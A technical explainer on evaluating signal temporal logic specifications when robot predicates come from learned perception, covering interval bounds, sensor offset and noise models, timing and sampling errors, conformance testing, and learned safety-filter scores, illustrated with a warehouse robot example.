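They construct these intervals with inclusion functions. An inclusion function for h takes an interval of possible states and returns an interval containing every value h can take there. If x lies between −1 and 2, for example, the narrowest interval an inclusion function for x² can return is [0, 4]. A program that multiplies [−1, 2] by itself without using the fact that both factors are the same number gets [−2, 4], which is also correct but less informative. Baird and colleagues also allow uncertainty in the predicate itself,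 such as a threshold known only to lie in some range. For a learned predicate with error bound ε, the natural choice is [ĥ − ε, ĥ + ε].

The rest of the formula then operates on intervals:

- The minimum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [min(a, c), min(b, d)].
- The maximum is [max(a, c), max(b, d)].
- The negation of [a, b] is [−b, −a].

Negation swaps the two ends of an interval, so the calculation accounts for polarity automatically. The lower end of the final interval comes from the dangerous direction of error for the predicate that determined it.

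The result is a lower and an upper bound on robustness, which give one of three verdicts. If the lower bound is at least 0, the formula is satisfied. If the upper bound is below 0, it is violated. Otherwise the verdict is undecided. Baird and colleagues count a robustness of exactly 0 as satisfied and note that other work sometimes leaves it undefined.

Suppose that in the warehouse the clearance error is at most 0.15 m and the dock error at most 0.1 m.

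| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance value, lower bound (m) | 1.35 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Clearance value, upper bound (m) | 1.65 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Dock value, lower bound (m) | −2.8 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.15 |
| Dock value, upper bound (m) | −2.6 | −1.8 | −1.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.35 |

"Always" takes the minimum of each clearance row and gives [0.05, 0.35]. "Eventually" takes the maximum of each dock row and gives [0.15, 0.35]. "And" combines them into [0.05, 0.35], so the run is accepted.

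If the clearance error can be as large as 0.25 m, "always" gives [−0.05, 0.45] and the whole formula gives [−0.05, 0.35]. The upper end is still 0.35 because the dock limits it. The verdict is now undecided because the formula's interval contains both negative and positive values. The verdict would be "violated" only if the whole interval were below zero. For example, with an error of at most 0.15 m, a clearance reading of 0.3 m at second 3 would give a predicate interval of [−0.35, −0.05], which is enough to violate the formula.

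A run that a single ε would reject can pass when each predicate has its own error bound. Suppose the clearance error is at most 0.05 m but the dock error can reach 0.22 m. A single ε must be 0.22, which is more than the ρ̂ of 0.2. With separate intervals, clearance gives [0.15, 0.25] and dock gives [0.03, 0.47], so the formula gives [0.03, 0.25]. The run passes because the larger error is in the dock predicate, which has the larger margin.

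Under Baird and colleagues' soundness theorem, the final interval contains the true robustness if each predicate interval contains the true predicate value. A verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is then correct, while an undecided verdict leaves open whether the formula is satisfied. The proof follows the same steps as the induction above, since each interval operation contains every result that its inputs allow. Like the acceptance rule, the theorem requires correct predicate intervals at all relevant instants. In the first section's scenario, a wall scanner measured 0.45 m at second 3 when the network estimated 0.7 m. This 0.25 m error would exceed an assumed bound of 0.15 m, and the interval [0.05, 0.35] would miss the true robustness of −0.05.

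### When the interval is as narrow as possible

A correct interval can still be wider than necessary. Baird and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if the formula has no negations, each predicate function never decreases as the signals increase, and each predicate interval is as narrow as possible. The lowest possible signals then produce all the lower bounds at once, and the highest possible signals produce all the upper bounds.

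The warehouse formula meets these conditions if we treat the predicate values as the signals, so the interval [−0.05, 0.35] is exact. If we know only that each clearance error is at most 0.25 m and each dock error is at most 0.1 m, the true run could satisfy or violate the requirement, and no algorithm could determine which.

Baird and colleagues tested the method on a recorded flight and on a simulated controller. In the first test, they flew a miniature blimp between four waypoints around a square region. The blimp had to be outside the square, or leave it within 3 seconds and stay out for 2 seconds. Its speed also had to fall to 2 m/s or less within 3 seconds. They allowed for errors of 0.02 m in each position coordinate and 0.075 m/s in each velocity component. The analysis showed that the blimp regularly violated the specification. Computing the intervals took 0.0073 seconds per time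 step, compared with 0.0035 for ordinary robustness, roughly as expected when computing two numbers instead of one.

The second test simulated an object moving along a line, with a controller choosing its acceleration. The object had to leave the band between 0.7 and 1.3 within 4 seconds, and whenever it was outside, it had to return within 2 seconds and stay inside for 2 seconds. Small disturbances affected its motion, and the controller knew the edges of the band only approximately. At each step, the program looked for the smallest control input that kept the lower bound on robustness at 0 or above. The band appears with both polarities in the formula for this task, so the worst-case position of its edges depends on whether the object has to leave or return.

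Finding a control input took 0.46 seconds per step, compared with 0.15 seconds for ordinary STL without disturbances or uncertain edges. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.25 seconds, so the robust version was too slow to run in real time on the laptop used. Checking an existing plan is much faster. With the band's edges fixed, an interval evaluation took 0.0014 seconds on average, while computing the exact range with a mixed-integer program took 0.015 seconds. The interval was as narrow as the exact range at 107 of 119 time steps, and at most 10% wider at 116. These figures come from one formula and very small disturbances, so they don't show how wide the intervals would be for a noisy camera.

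### Lost dependency

The extra width comes from treating two appearances of the same quantity as if their errors could differ. For example, the formula "p or not p" is always true. Suppose the predicate for p has a reading of 0.15 and an error of at most 0.2. Its interval is [−0.05, 0.35], and the interval for "not p" is [−0.35, 0.05]. Taking the larger of the two lower ends and the larger of the two upper ends gives [−0.05, 0.35], so the verdict is undecided.

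The interval calculation gives a lower bound of −0.05 because it treats the two halves of the formula as independent, although both depend on the same true value of p. To reach that bound, p would have to be −0.05 in the first half and 0.35 in the second. If v is the true value, the robustness is the larger of v and −v, which is never negative, and the exact range is [0, 0.35].

A designer can simplify "p or not p" by hand, but the same problem arises in useful requirements. Suppose the warehouse robot's clearance must not fall by more than 0.4 m from one second to the next. The readings at seconds 2 and 3 are 0.9 m and 0.7 m, a fall of 0.2 m. If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.15 m, interval arithmetic puts the true fall between −0.1 and 0.5 m, so the verdict is undecided. But if every reading is short by the same amount because the camera sits too far forward, the errors cancel in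 the subtraction and the true fall is exactly 0.2 m.

### Separating a constant offset from noise

Visconti, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals*, evaluate temporal formulas on intervals under the assumption that each reading has its own unrelated error. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022), in *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, split the error into two parts. One is an offset o, which is unknown but the same for every reading from a sensor. The other is noise eₜ, which can differ from one reading to the next. Each has its own bound, and

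reading at time t = true value at time t + o + eₜ.

The split follows an international standard for measurement accuracy, ISO 5725, and sensor data sheets routinely give both bounds.

The same offset affects readings taken at different times, so their errors are related. In an example modelled on theirs, a quantity must stay between 2 and 5, and the offset and the noise are each at most 0.5, so a reading can be wrong by up to 1. One reading is 5.7 and a later one is 1.6, so the true values lie in [4.7, 6.7] and [0.6, 2.6]. Both intervals overlap the permitted range, so the interval method returns an undecided verdict.

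Suppose both true values were in the permitted range. For the first to be at most 5, the offset and noise together must be at least 0.7. The noise is at most 0.5, so the offset must be at least 0.2. For the second to be at least 2, the offset and noise together must be at most −0.4. The noise is at least −0.5, so the offset must be at most 0.1. No offset meets both conditions, so the quantity must have left the permitted range at least once, but we can't tell at which of the two times.

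The published example has a second reading of 2.6, which is supposed to produce the same contradiction but doesn't. With an offset of 0.4, noise of 0.4 in the first reading and none in the second, the true values are 4.9 and 2.2, both within range. The method is correct despite this error in the example, and a second reading below 1.7 gives the intended result.

Using this model for a learned predicate requires evidence that part of the predicate's error is constant. A tilted camera might shift all distance readings by nearly the same amount, but an error caused by a half-hidden person changes as the person moves. If the designer assumes a constant offset and the offset drifts, the extra verdicts may be wrong. A referee of *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* asked how one would know the two bounds, and whether the approach is still sound if they are guesses. Finkbeiner and colleagues treat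 the data sheet as a contract with the sensor's manufacturer, and all their conclusions depend on the sensor meeting it. A trained network usually has no such contract, so the designer has to establish both bounds by measurement.

### What exact verdicts cost

Finkbeiner and colleagues call a monitor (a program that checks a formula against readings) exact if it always finishes, never gives a wrong verdict, and returns "undecided" only when the readings are consistent with both outcomes. Interval STL meets the first two conditions but can fail the third. For example, it can return "undecided" for "p or not p", which is always true.

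Their exact monitor uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and can prove that none exist. The constraints include the formula and have one variable for each sensor's offset, each reading's noise and each true value. The monitor uses the solver to check whether a true signal consistent with the readings could violate the formula, and whether one could satisfy it. If both are possible, the verdict is undecided. If only one is possible, that outcome is certain. For "p or not p", no value of p violates the formula, so the verdict is "satisfied".

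This is exact for discrete time and linear predicates. The method still applies when a learned predicate is nonlinear in the camera image, because the designer can treat ĥ as the sensor reading and h as the true value. The predicate is then h ≥ 0, which is linear in h.

The monitor can also use a linear model of how the system moves. Finkbeiner and colleagues demonstrate this on a system with two variables, x and y, whose state turns by 45° at each step, and require y to be at least 0.2 at five consecutive instants. One solver took about 300 milliseconds to prove a violation, and another took 9.4 milliseconds on a faster computer. These run times are little evidence of how long a solver would need for a hard case, because this problem is small and easy. After four steps the state has turned by 180°, so y is the negative of its starting value, to within about 0.24 because of disturbances.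 It therefore can't be at least 0.2 at both the first and last instants, whatever the sensor reads.

Exact monitoring is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove this by encoding the standard satisfiability problem as a monitoring problem. If every sensor reads 0 with some noise, each true value could be positive or negative, and monitoring requires finding out whether any combination of signs satisfies the formula. The result doesn't depend on the offset, so exact monitoring is just as hard under the simpler error model of Visconti and colleagues. By contrast, checking a formula on readings known to be correct takes polynomial time.

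Real sensors usually rule out some combinations of truth values. In the warehouse run, with a clearance error of up to 0.25 m and a dock error of up to 0.1 m, only the clearance at second 3 and the dock distance at second 4 could be on either side of their thresholds. This leaves four combinations to consider instead of 4,096.

Memory can also become a problem for a monitor that runs indefinitely. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) considers an industrial robot whose position the monitor estimates by adding up noisy acceleration readings. Each reading introduces a new unknown error that affects every later position, so an exact record of the errors keeps growing while the robot runs. The monitor limits the record's size by merging some of the errors, which slightly enlarges the set of possible positions. This keeps the verdicts sound but can make them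 less precise.

A monitor that checks each moment separately can also miss violations that are only evident from the whole run. At each step, some possible true signal may obey the rule, even though no single signal obeys it throughout, as with the readings of 5.7 and 1.6. *Precision in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2026) describes an SMT-based method that searches the complete recording for one possible true signal that obeys the rule at every step. It can detect violations that the step-by-step monitor misses, but only after the run, when the robot can no longer avoid them.

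## Errors of timing and events between samples

A reading can be accurate but belong to the wrong instant, because the network takes time to process an image, two clocks disagree, or a robot carries out its plan late. Readings taken once a second also miss anything that happens between them. An error bound that compares each reading with the truth at the same instant covers neither problem.

### Accurate values at the wrong time

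Suppose the warehouse camera's clock is one second behind, so the camera stamps the frame taken at second 6 as second 5. The network estimates every distance perfectly. According to the readings, the robot is 0.05 m from its dock at second 5, so F[0,5](g ≤ 0.3) holds with a margin of 0.25 m. The robot actually reached that position at second 6. At second 5 it was still 0.4 m away, so it missed the deadline.

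The reading for second 5 is 0.35 m too short, which is more than the margin. But the designer would not find this error by testing the network, because its estimate for each frame matches the scene in that frame. The size of the error depends on how far the robot moved during the missing second.

A delay in only one sensor can hide a violation even when the formula has no deadline. The earlier speed rule, for example, limits the robot to 0.3 m/s whenever a person is within 1 m. If a person comes within 1 m at 2.0 s and the robot slows to 0.3 m/s at 2.3 s, the robot breaks the rule for 0.3 seconds. But suppose the wheel sensors report the speed immediately, while the camera's distance readings arrive 0.5 seconds late. In the monitor's record, the person comes within 1 m at 2.5 s, when the robot is already slow, so the rule appears to hold. If both sensors had been 0.5 seconds late, the record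 would still have shown the violation.

### How far the predicates can shift

Donzé and Maler's time robustness measures this kind of tolerance in seconds. For a predicate at time t, it is how long the predicate keeps its current truth value, counted as positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The duration measured backward from t is how much later the signal could run without changing that truth value, and the duration measured forward is how much earlier it could run. The usual minimum and maximum rules then combine these numbers.

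Suppose the warehouse robot docks at second 5 and stays there until second 15. The dock predicate is false one sample before second 5, so its time robustness, measured backward, is 0 at second 5 and negative at earlier seconds. "Eventually" takes the maximum, 0, so the formula has no proven tolerance for lateness, despite its margin of 0.25 m. If the robot had docked at second 3, the tolerance would be 2 seconds.

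Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, distinguish time shifts that all predicates share from shifts that differ by predicate. Their synchronous temporal robustness measures how far forward or back in time the whole formula keeps its truth value. Any shared shift smaller than its size preserves the verdict, and some shift at or just beyond that size changes it. Their asynchronous version follows Donzé and Maler in starting from the predicates and applying the recursive rules. If its size is r, each predicate can shift by a different amount less than r without changing the verdict, provided that all the shifts are in the same direction.

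In the monitor's record of the speed rule, the robot slows at 2.3 s and the person arrives at 2.5 s. If the robot then stays slow, the asynchronous tolerance for earlier events is 0.2 s. The camera's 0.5 s delay exceeds this tolerance, so calculating it would have shown the designer the problem. The synchronous tolerance is unlimited, because shifting both signals by the same amount never makes the robot fast while the person is near.

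The asynchronous value is never larger in magnitude than the synchronous one. Rodionova and colleagues prove that the two are equal for satisfied formulas that contain only "and" and "always", with any negations applied directly to predicates. For other formulas, the recursion can give a tolerance that is too small. For example, the robot stays docked for 10 seconds after second 5, so the asynchronous tolerance for early docking is 10 seconds. But if everything happened 12 seconds earlier, the robot would be at the dock until second 3 and would still satisfy the formula. The true limit here is the synchronous value, 15 seconds, because the formula has only one predicate.

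The timestamps in an event log may be wrong. *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request at time 5 that needs an answer 10 to 20 time units later. Answers at times 16, 22 and 20 all meet the requirement, but they can move by only 1, 3 and 5 units respectively before they might break it. These tolerances assume that the request's timestamp is right. If the request really came 0.6 units later than recorded and the answer at 16 came 0.6 units earlier, the delay was 9.8 units, which is too short.

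Silvetti and colleagues prove that time robustness changes by no more than the sum of all the timestamp errors, a bound that grows with the length of the log. But each window in the formula compares only two timestamps, so the induction used to propagate value errors through minima and maxima also gives a bound of twice the largest timestamp error.

### Tolerating both errors at once

A run that can tolerate a value error and a timing error separately may not tolerate both at once. Suppose the warehouse robot lifts a load during the first second and must stay at least 0.8 m from people while it does so, G[0,1](d ≥ 0.8). The readings at seconds 0 and 1 are 2.0 m and 1.4 m, so the robot has 0.6 m to spare. If the true events came one second earlier than recorded, the 0.9 m reading from second 2 would fall inside the window, leaving only 0.1 m. A two-second shift would also bring in the 0.7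 m reading from second 3 and break the rule. Events later than recorded would do no harm, because the person was farther away before second 0. The run can tolerate a value error of 0.6 m with no shift, or 0.1 m with a one-second shift, but not 0.6 m with a one-second shift.

*Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) defines robustness as a set of pairs, each giving a limit on spatial error and a limit on timing error. A pair belongs to the set if the signal satisfies the formula under every combination of errors up to those limits, and neither limit can be raised without lowering the other. For the lifting rule, the set contains (0.6 m, 0 s) and (0.1 m, 1 s).

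Finding the exact set is generally intractable, because it requires checking the formula on every possible disturbed trace. Schön and Lindemann instead compute a set for each predicate at each instant and combine the sets recursively. For "and" and "always", they keep the combinations of errors that every part can tolerate, and for "or" and "eventually", those that at least one part can tolerate. They prove that the result never overstates the true tolerance, though it may understate it.

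The running example is a simulated F-16 flight of 1,848 time steps. The jet must avoid a no-fly zone, leave a threat corridor by step 581, and later climb from below 1,600 feet to above 1,800 feet within 300 steps. Each of the three position coordinates can have its own delay, so a disturbed trace may combine an old eastward position with a new altitude and put the jet somewhere it never was. This is realistic if separate instruments supply the coordinates. If a network reads every quantity from the same camera frame, they all share that frame's delay, and a shared shift describes the error better.

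Schön and Lindemann also explain why time cannot be treated as just another spatial dimension. A time shift that barely changes a slow signal's values can completely change a fast one's, so seconds have no fixed equivalent in metres. A designer who can bound how fast a predicate changes can still calculate the worst-case effect of a shift.

### Converting a delay into metres

Suppose the true predicate value h changes by at most L per second. If a reading timestamped t actually describes a moment up to τ seconds away, the delay adds at most Lτ to the reading's error. For example, with L = 1 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds at most 0.2 m. The robustness degree is off by no more than the largest error in the readings, so the designer can account for the delay by adding Lτ to the error bound ε.

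At the ends of a time window, a shift brings in moments from just before or just after the window, so the limit on the rate of change must hold there as well. If the recording starts at second 0, it contains no information about the half second before.

Some predicates have no finite limit L on their rate of change. When a gripper sensor switches from "open" to "closed", its value jumps instantly, so a margin smaller than the whole jump can't cover even a brief delay. Requirements on such signals need a margin in seconds. L must also apply to the true predicate h. Smooth readings from the network don't establish this limit, because they may lag behind a fast-moving person.

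### What can happen between two samples

The same limit shows how far a signal can dip between samples. Suppose two consecutive readings are accurate, have values a and b, and are Δ seconds apart. At s seconds after the first, h is at least a − Ls, since it can't have fallen faster than L. It is also at least b − L(Δ − s), since it can't rise to b any faster. The lowest point allowed by both limits is where they meet, and the value there is

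(a + b − LΔ)/2.

If a = b, this is LΔ/2 below the readings. If they differ, the possible dip below the smaller one is less than LΔ/2.

The warehouse clearances at seconds 2 and 3 are 0.9 m and 0.7 m. With L = 1 m/s and Δ = 1 s, the true clearance could have been as low as (0.9 + 0.7 − 1)/2 = 0.3 m, at 2.6 s. That would violate the 0.5 m rule, although both readings are accurate and satisfy it. The designer would need a margin of 0.5 m to rule out a hidden violation at this sampling rate, or 0.05 m with samples every 0.1 s.

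Events between samples are less of a problem for "eventually" than for "always". If an accurate sample shows the robot at its dock, the robot was there, whatever happened between samples. The samples can still miss a brief visit, which could make a requirement that was met appear unmet.

For the warehouse formula, the three allowances add up. The designer can accept a run if

ρ̂ ≥ ε + Lτ + LΔ/2.

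If readings arrive every 0.1 seconds, with a value error of up to 0.05 m and a delay of up to 0.05 seconds, the required margin is 0.15 m. A run with robustness ρ̂ = 0.2 m would pass. Faster sampling reduces only the part of the margin that covers the time between readings. It also makes the bound ε on value error harder to justify, because ε must then hold for 102 readings instead of twelve.

Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, established this approach for metric interval temporal logic (MITL), a relative of STL whose time windows can't be single instants. They assume a bound on how far the signal can move in a given length of time. The simplest case is a signal with a bounded rate of change, or Lipschitz constant. If the robustness of the sampled signal exceeds the distance the signal can move between samples, that movement can't change the verdict.

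One of their example signals is sin t + sin 2t, sampled every 0.2 time units. Its rate of change never exceeds 3, so it can rise at most 0.3 above the nearest sample. The highest sample is about 1.76, which proves that the signal stays below 2.1. The signal also stays below 2, but this method can't prove it from these samples.

The samples must also be dense enough for the time windows in the formula. With one sample per second, the window from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds contains no samples. "Always" would then be true by default and "eventually" would be false, whatever the signal did. Nested operators make this harder because an inner window can begin between two samples. The main results of *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2009) cover only formulas without nested temporal operators.

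*Temporally Robust Multi-Agent STL Motion Planning in Continuous Time* (2023) points out that sampling also limits the precision of time robustness. Based on the one-second readings, the docking requirement had no tolerance for lateness. But the robot was 0.4 m from its dock at second 4 and 0.05 m away at second 5. If it kept moving toward the dock at no more than 1 m/s, it must have crossed the 0.3 m line between 4.1 and 4.75 s, so the true tolerance is between 0.25 and 0.9 s.

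These calculations all depend on L, which for clearance is the fastest speed at which the robot and a person can approach each other. Fainekos and Pappas mention that one can estimate a Lipschitz constant from sampled values, but this is risky for safety because the samples can't show movement faster than the estimate if it begins and ends between them. In the warehouse, the largest change between consecutive clearance readings is 0.6 m. Using L = 0.6 m/s puts the lowest possible clearance at exactly 0.5 m, so the run would pass.

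### From a model's trace to the real one

A robot that plans with a simulator or a world model checks the formula on a predicted trace, and the real trace may differ from it in value and timing. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) measures the difference with two numbers, τ and ε. Two traces are close if every value in either trace is within ε of a value that the other trace takes no more than τ earlier or later. The full definition also limits the comparison to a duration T and a number J of discrete jumps, such as changes of gear.

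If one trace satisfies a formula, the other then satisfies a modified version of it. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) gives rules for rewriting a formula that the model satisfies into one that the system derived from it satisfies. For the docking requirement, if the predicted trace comes within 0.3 m of the dock by second 5, the real one comes within (0.3 + ε) m by second 5 + τ. The real robot may therefore be later and farther away than the original requirement allows.

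To guarantee the original requirement, the designer has to check a stricter formula on the prediction. For the warehouse robot this is

G[0,5+τ](d ≥ 0.5 + ε) ∧ F[0,5−τ](g ≤ 0.3 − ε).

With τ = 0.5 s and ε = 0.1 m, the predicted clearance must be at least 0.6 m for 5.5 s, and the robot must come within 0.2 m of its dock by 4.5 s. The warehouse readings, taken as a prediction, fail because the only reading within 0.2 m of the dock is at second 5. The planner in *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026) includes both kinds of margin in a similar way, by requiring each predicate's value to be above 0 and extending the time intervals.

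Conformance compares all the outputs at one moment with all the outputs at another. It therefore accounts only for time shifts that all the outputs share, as Rodionova and colleagues note. If the camera lags but the wheel sensors don't, as in the speed rule, the mismatch increases ε.

Conformance also doesn't require matching moments to come in the same order. Suppose the model predicts that a gate closes at 2.0 s and the robot sets off at 2.4 s, each marked by a brief pulse. In reality the pulses come in the opposite order, so the robot sets off before the gate closes. With τ = 0.5 s the traces still count as close. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) uses a stricter distance, which allows stretching and compressing time but preserves the order of events. Traces that are close by this distance satisfy similar formulas, even in a timed logic that can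 compare the delays between several events.

The guarantee also requires values of τ and ε that hold for every run it covers. Conformance testing searches for the inputs that produce the largest difference between the model and the real system. The largest difference found is a lower limit on the worst case, so a designer who uses it as the bound assumes that the search missed no larger difference.

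## What number a learned predicate returns

A designer can add up the allowances for misreading, delay and sampling because all of them are in metres, but this works only if the learned predicate also returns metres. Many learned predicates instead return a classifier's score or a distance between two latent vectors. The minimum and maximum rules work on any real numbers, so a program can compute a robustness degree of 0.2 from such scores as easily as from distances in metres. The designer then has to work out whether that 0.2 corresponds to anything physical.

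### A reading in metres

The warehouse network learned by regression from images paired with measured distances. Its output is in the same unit as those distances, so a robustness degree of 0.2 means the estimated clearance never fell below 0.7 m. The designer can use a laser scanner to measure the network's error in that unit and compare it directly with the margin.

A learned predicate can return a value in metres and still be wrong. Suppose an image shows a person half hidden behind a pallet, and in similar training images the true clearance was 0.4 m half the time and 1.0 m the other half. A network trained to minimize squared error will return the average, 0.7 m. If the required clearance is 0.5 m, the predicate value is then 0.2 m, while the true value is either −0.1 m or 0.5 m.

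### Robustness from predicted futures

Some predicates have no obvious distance to regress. Whether two cars are in the same lane depends on their positions, but how firmly they are in the same lane also depends on whether one of them is drifting out. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, base the number on predicted futures instead. They start from the current traffic situation and sample 1,000 manoeuvres that the car could carry out over the next 1.5 seconds. They then calculate P, the average share of these futures in which the predicate keeps its current truth value. If the predicate is true now, its robustness is

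(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min),

where P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest values of P in the data for situations where the predicate is true. If it is false now, they use the range for false situations and put a minus sign in front. The result lies between −1 and 1.

The same robustness score can mean different things for different predicates. For "in the same lane", P ranges from 0.19 to 0.99 when the predicate is true, so a robustness of 0.2 means the cars remain in the same lane in about 35% of the sampled futures. For "keeps the lane's speed limit", 0.2 corresponds to about 60%. For "brakes abruptly", P ranges only from 0.387 to 0.415, so the whole scale from 0 to 1 covers less than three percentage points. Sampling 1,000 manoeuvres gives a standard error of up to 1.5 points, more than half of that range.

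Lin and colleagues draw the speed and lateral position at the end of each manoeuvre uniformly from fixed intervals, so an unlikely swerve counts as much towards these percentages as ordinary lane-keeping. The percentages therefore also aren't forecasts of what the driver will do. A different choice of manoeuvres would change the score even if nothing on the road changed.

Sampling is too slow to repeat while driving, so a trained Gaussian process, a regression method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, predicts the score in about 4 milliseconds. On recorded German motorway traffic, the sign of its output was correct in nearly every test case. This is weak evidence for camera-based predicates, because the inputs were recorded vehicle states and included the predicate's current truth value, which a network that reads camera images would have to infer from the images.

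The score did help with planning. Across 100 recorded scenarios, 88% of the trajectories planned with it had higher robustness than the human driver's, compared with 54% for a planner using hand-written robustness functions. But each planner used its own score, so the percentages don't show which followed the traffic rules better.

### A classifier's score

People can label some failures only as present or absent. Someone watching a robot lift an open bag of sweets can label the frames in which sweets have spilled, but can't say how close the other frames are to a spill. A classifier trained on these labels returns a positive number for frames it classifies as safe and a negative number for those it classifies as failures.

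The labels determine what the sign of a learned predicate's output means, but its size depends on the training method. A common method penalizes any safe example that scores below some target, such as 0.75, and any failure that scores above −0.75. Once a safe example reaches the target, its penalty is zero, so training does not require a state 2 m from an obstacle to score higher than one 5 cm away. Multiplying every score by ten would also leave all the labels unchanged.

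The grounding error ĥ − h is hard to define because the labels give only the sign of h. A designer can count how often ĥ has the wrong sign, but has no true value of h to subtract from a learned score ĥ of 0.2.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, studied what happens when a safety controller relies on the size of such a score. Their controller computes a value function V, which looks ahead from the current state s:

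V(s) = min{ĥ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the next state. V is the highest robustness of "ĥ is always at least 0" that the robot can still achieve from s. If V is negative, no sequence of actions can avoid failure.

A simple safety filter lets the robot follow its normal policy until V gets close to zero, and then switches to a backup policy. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. At each step, the filter chooses the action closest to the normal one that keeps the next value of V at or above a fixed fraction of its current value. With a fraction of 0.9, V may fall from 0.8 to 0.72 in one step, but no further. The robot therefore starts to correct its course well before the boundary.

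This only works if V falls gradually as the robot approaches danger. A classifier's score tends to jump at the boundary and stay nearly constant on either side, so V does the same. Nakamura and colleagues call this saturation. In their simulation of a car approaching obstacles, all the sampled steering actions had similarly high values, and the filter couldn't distinguish the riskier ones until the last moment.

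### What the Lipschitz theorem requires

Their theorem relates the steepness of V to the steepness of ĥ. It uses a discounted version of V, common in reinforcement learning, with a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ĥ(s) + γ min{ĥ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

Let L_h and L_V be the Lipschitz constants of ĥ and V, and let L_f be the most by which one time step can multiply the distance between two states under the same action. If γL_f < 1, then

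L_V ≤ L_h · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}.

To see why, take two states a distance r apart. If the current score ĥ determines the minimum, their values of V differ by at most L_h r. If the future value determines it, the next states are at most L_f r apart, so the values of V differ by at most (1 − γ)L_h r + γL_f L_V r. Since L_V is the smallest Lipschitz constant of V, either L_V ≤ L_h or L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_h + γL_f L_V. Solving the second inequality for L_V gives the other term in the theorem.

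The theorem shows that a smooth ĥ is enough to make V smooth. It gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a steep ĥ always makes V steep. The evidence for that comes from the simulations.

The condition γL_f < 1 is also strict. With the study's discount factor of 0.995, L_f must be below about 1.005, so nearby states may move apart by at most about 0.5% per step. Even the simulated car has an L_f of about 1.05 if a radian of heading counts as much as a unit of distance, because two cars that start at the same place with slightly different headings drift apart. Scaling the heading differently could bring L_f below the limit. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may not hold for a learned latent space, and that contact between objects can make L_f large. They use the theorem as a reason to train smoother scores and do not claim a formal safety guarantee.

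### Smoother scores from the same labels

Adding a gradient penalty to the training loss produces a smoother score. The training program picks a safe latent state and a failed one, chooses a random point on the straight line between them, and penalizes the classifier if its slope there differs from a target β. A second loss term raises the scores of safe states and lowers those of failures. Adding 5 to every score would change neither term, so these two terms don't determine where zero lies. A third term therefore penalizes scores with the wrong sign.

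In the car simulation, the gradient penalty reduced the largest change in score between consecutive steps from an average of 1.2 to 0.17, with no loss of accuracy. All the filters kept the car safe in at least 97% of runs, compared with 41% without a filter. The barrier filter's average steering correction was 45% smaller than the switching filter's with the penalty (1.1 against 2.0) and 13% smaller without it (1.3 against 1.5). The difference grew partly because the penalty made the switching filter's corrections larger. Compared with the switching filter without the penalty, the barrier filter with the penalty made corrections about 27% smaller.

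The hardware test used a robot arm that had learned both safe and unsafe ways to pick up an open bag of sweets. The test included 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, smoother score | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, ordinary classifier score | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smoother score | 0% | 20% | 80% |

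Every filter in this comparison prevented all the spills. The rise from 38% to 80% came from the robot stalling less often, because a smoother score let the filter find actions that were both safe and useful. In these trials, a score with the correct sign was enough for safety, but its size affected whether the robot finished the task.

A second change was to train the value function on a mixture of cautious actions and the robot's normal ones. In a separate test with an unsafe lifting motion, a robot using a version trained only on cautious actions moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials. That version's estimates were unreliable for the kind of actions the filter had to evaluate.

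### A smooth score is still not a distance

The filters require a safety margin of 0.2 in the simulation and 0.05 on the robot arm to allow for errors in the learned boundary. Neither margin is in metres. The target slope β was 0.1 per unit of latent distance in the simulation and 0.02 on the arm. If the classifier had exactly these slopes, a score of 0.2 would be 2 latent units from the boundary in the simulation and 10 on the arm. Nakamura and colleagues set β from the classifier's average slope at the start of training, so the scale depends partly on the network's initial weights. They then adjusted another setting to keep the scores from going far beyond 1.

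A smooth score may still rise and fall with the distance to failure. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this for classifiers built on several image encoders, also with a gradient penalty. It correlated the score with the true distance to failure, or with the failure label if the simulator supplied no distance. For a simulated car seen from above, the correlation was mostly above 0.9. For a car following another in the CARLA driving simulator, the correlations for four pretrained encoders were between 0.24 and 0.60.

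Even a high correlation can leave errors too large for a safety margin. Suppose the correlation is 0.95 and the true distances have a standard deviation of 1 m. The best straight-line conversion from score to metres would have a typical error of about 0.31 m, which is more than the warehouse run's margin of 0.2 m.

A better classifier doesn't always make a better filter. In a task where a humanoid robot puts an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl, one fine-tuned encoder's score correlated at 0.62 with the failure labels, compared with 0.45 for another's. But the filter built on the first encoder averaged 4.62 violations per run, while the filter built on the second averaged 0.42. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the first encoder's much longer latent vector made the value function harder to learn.

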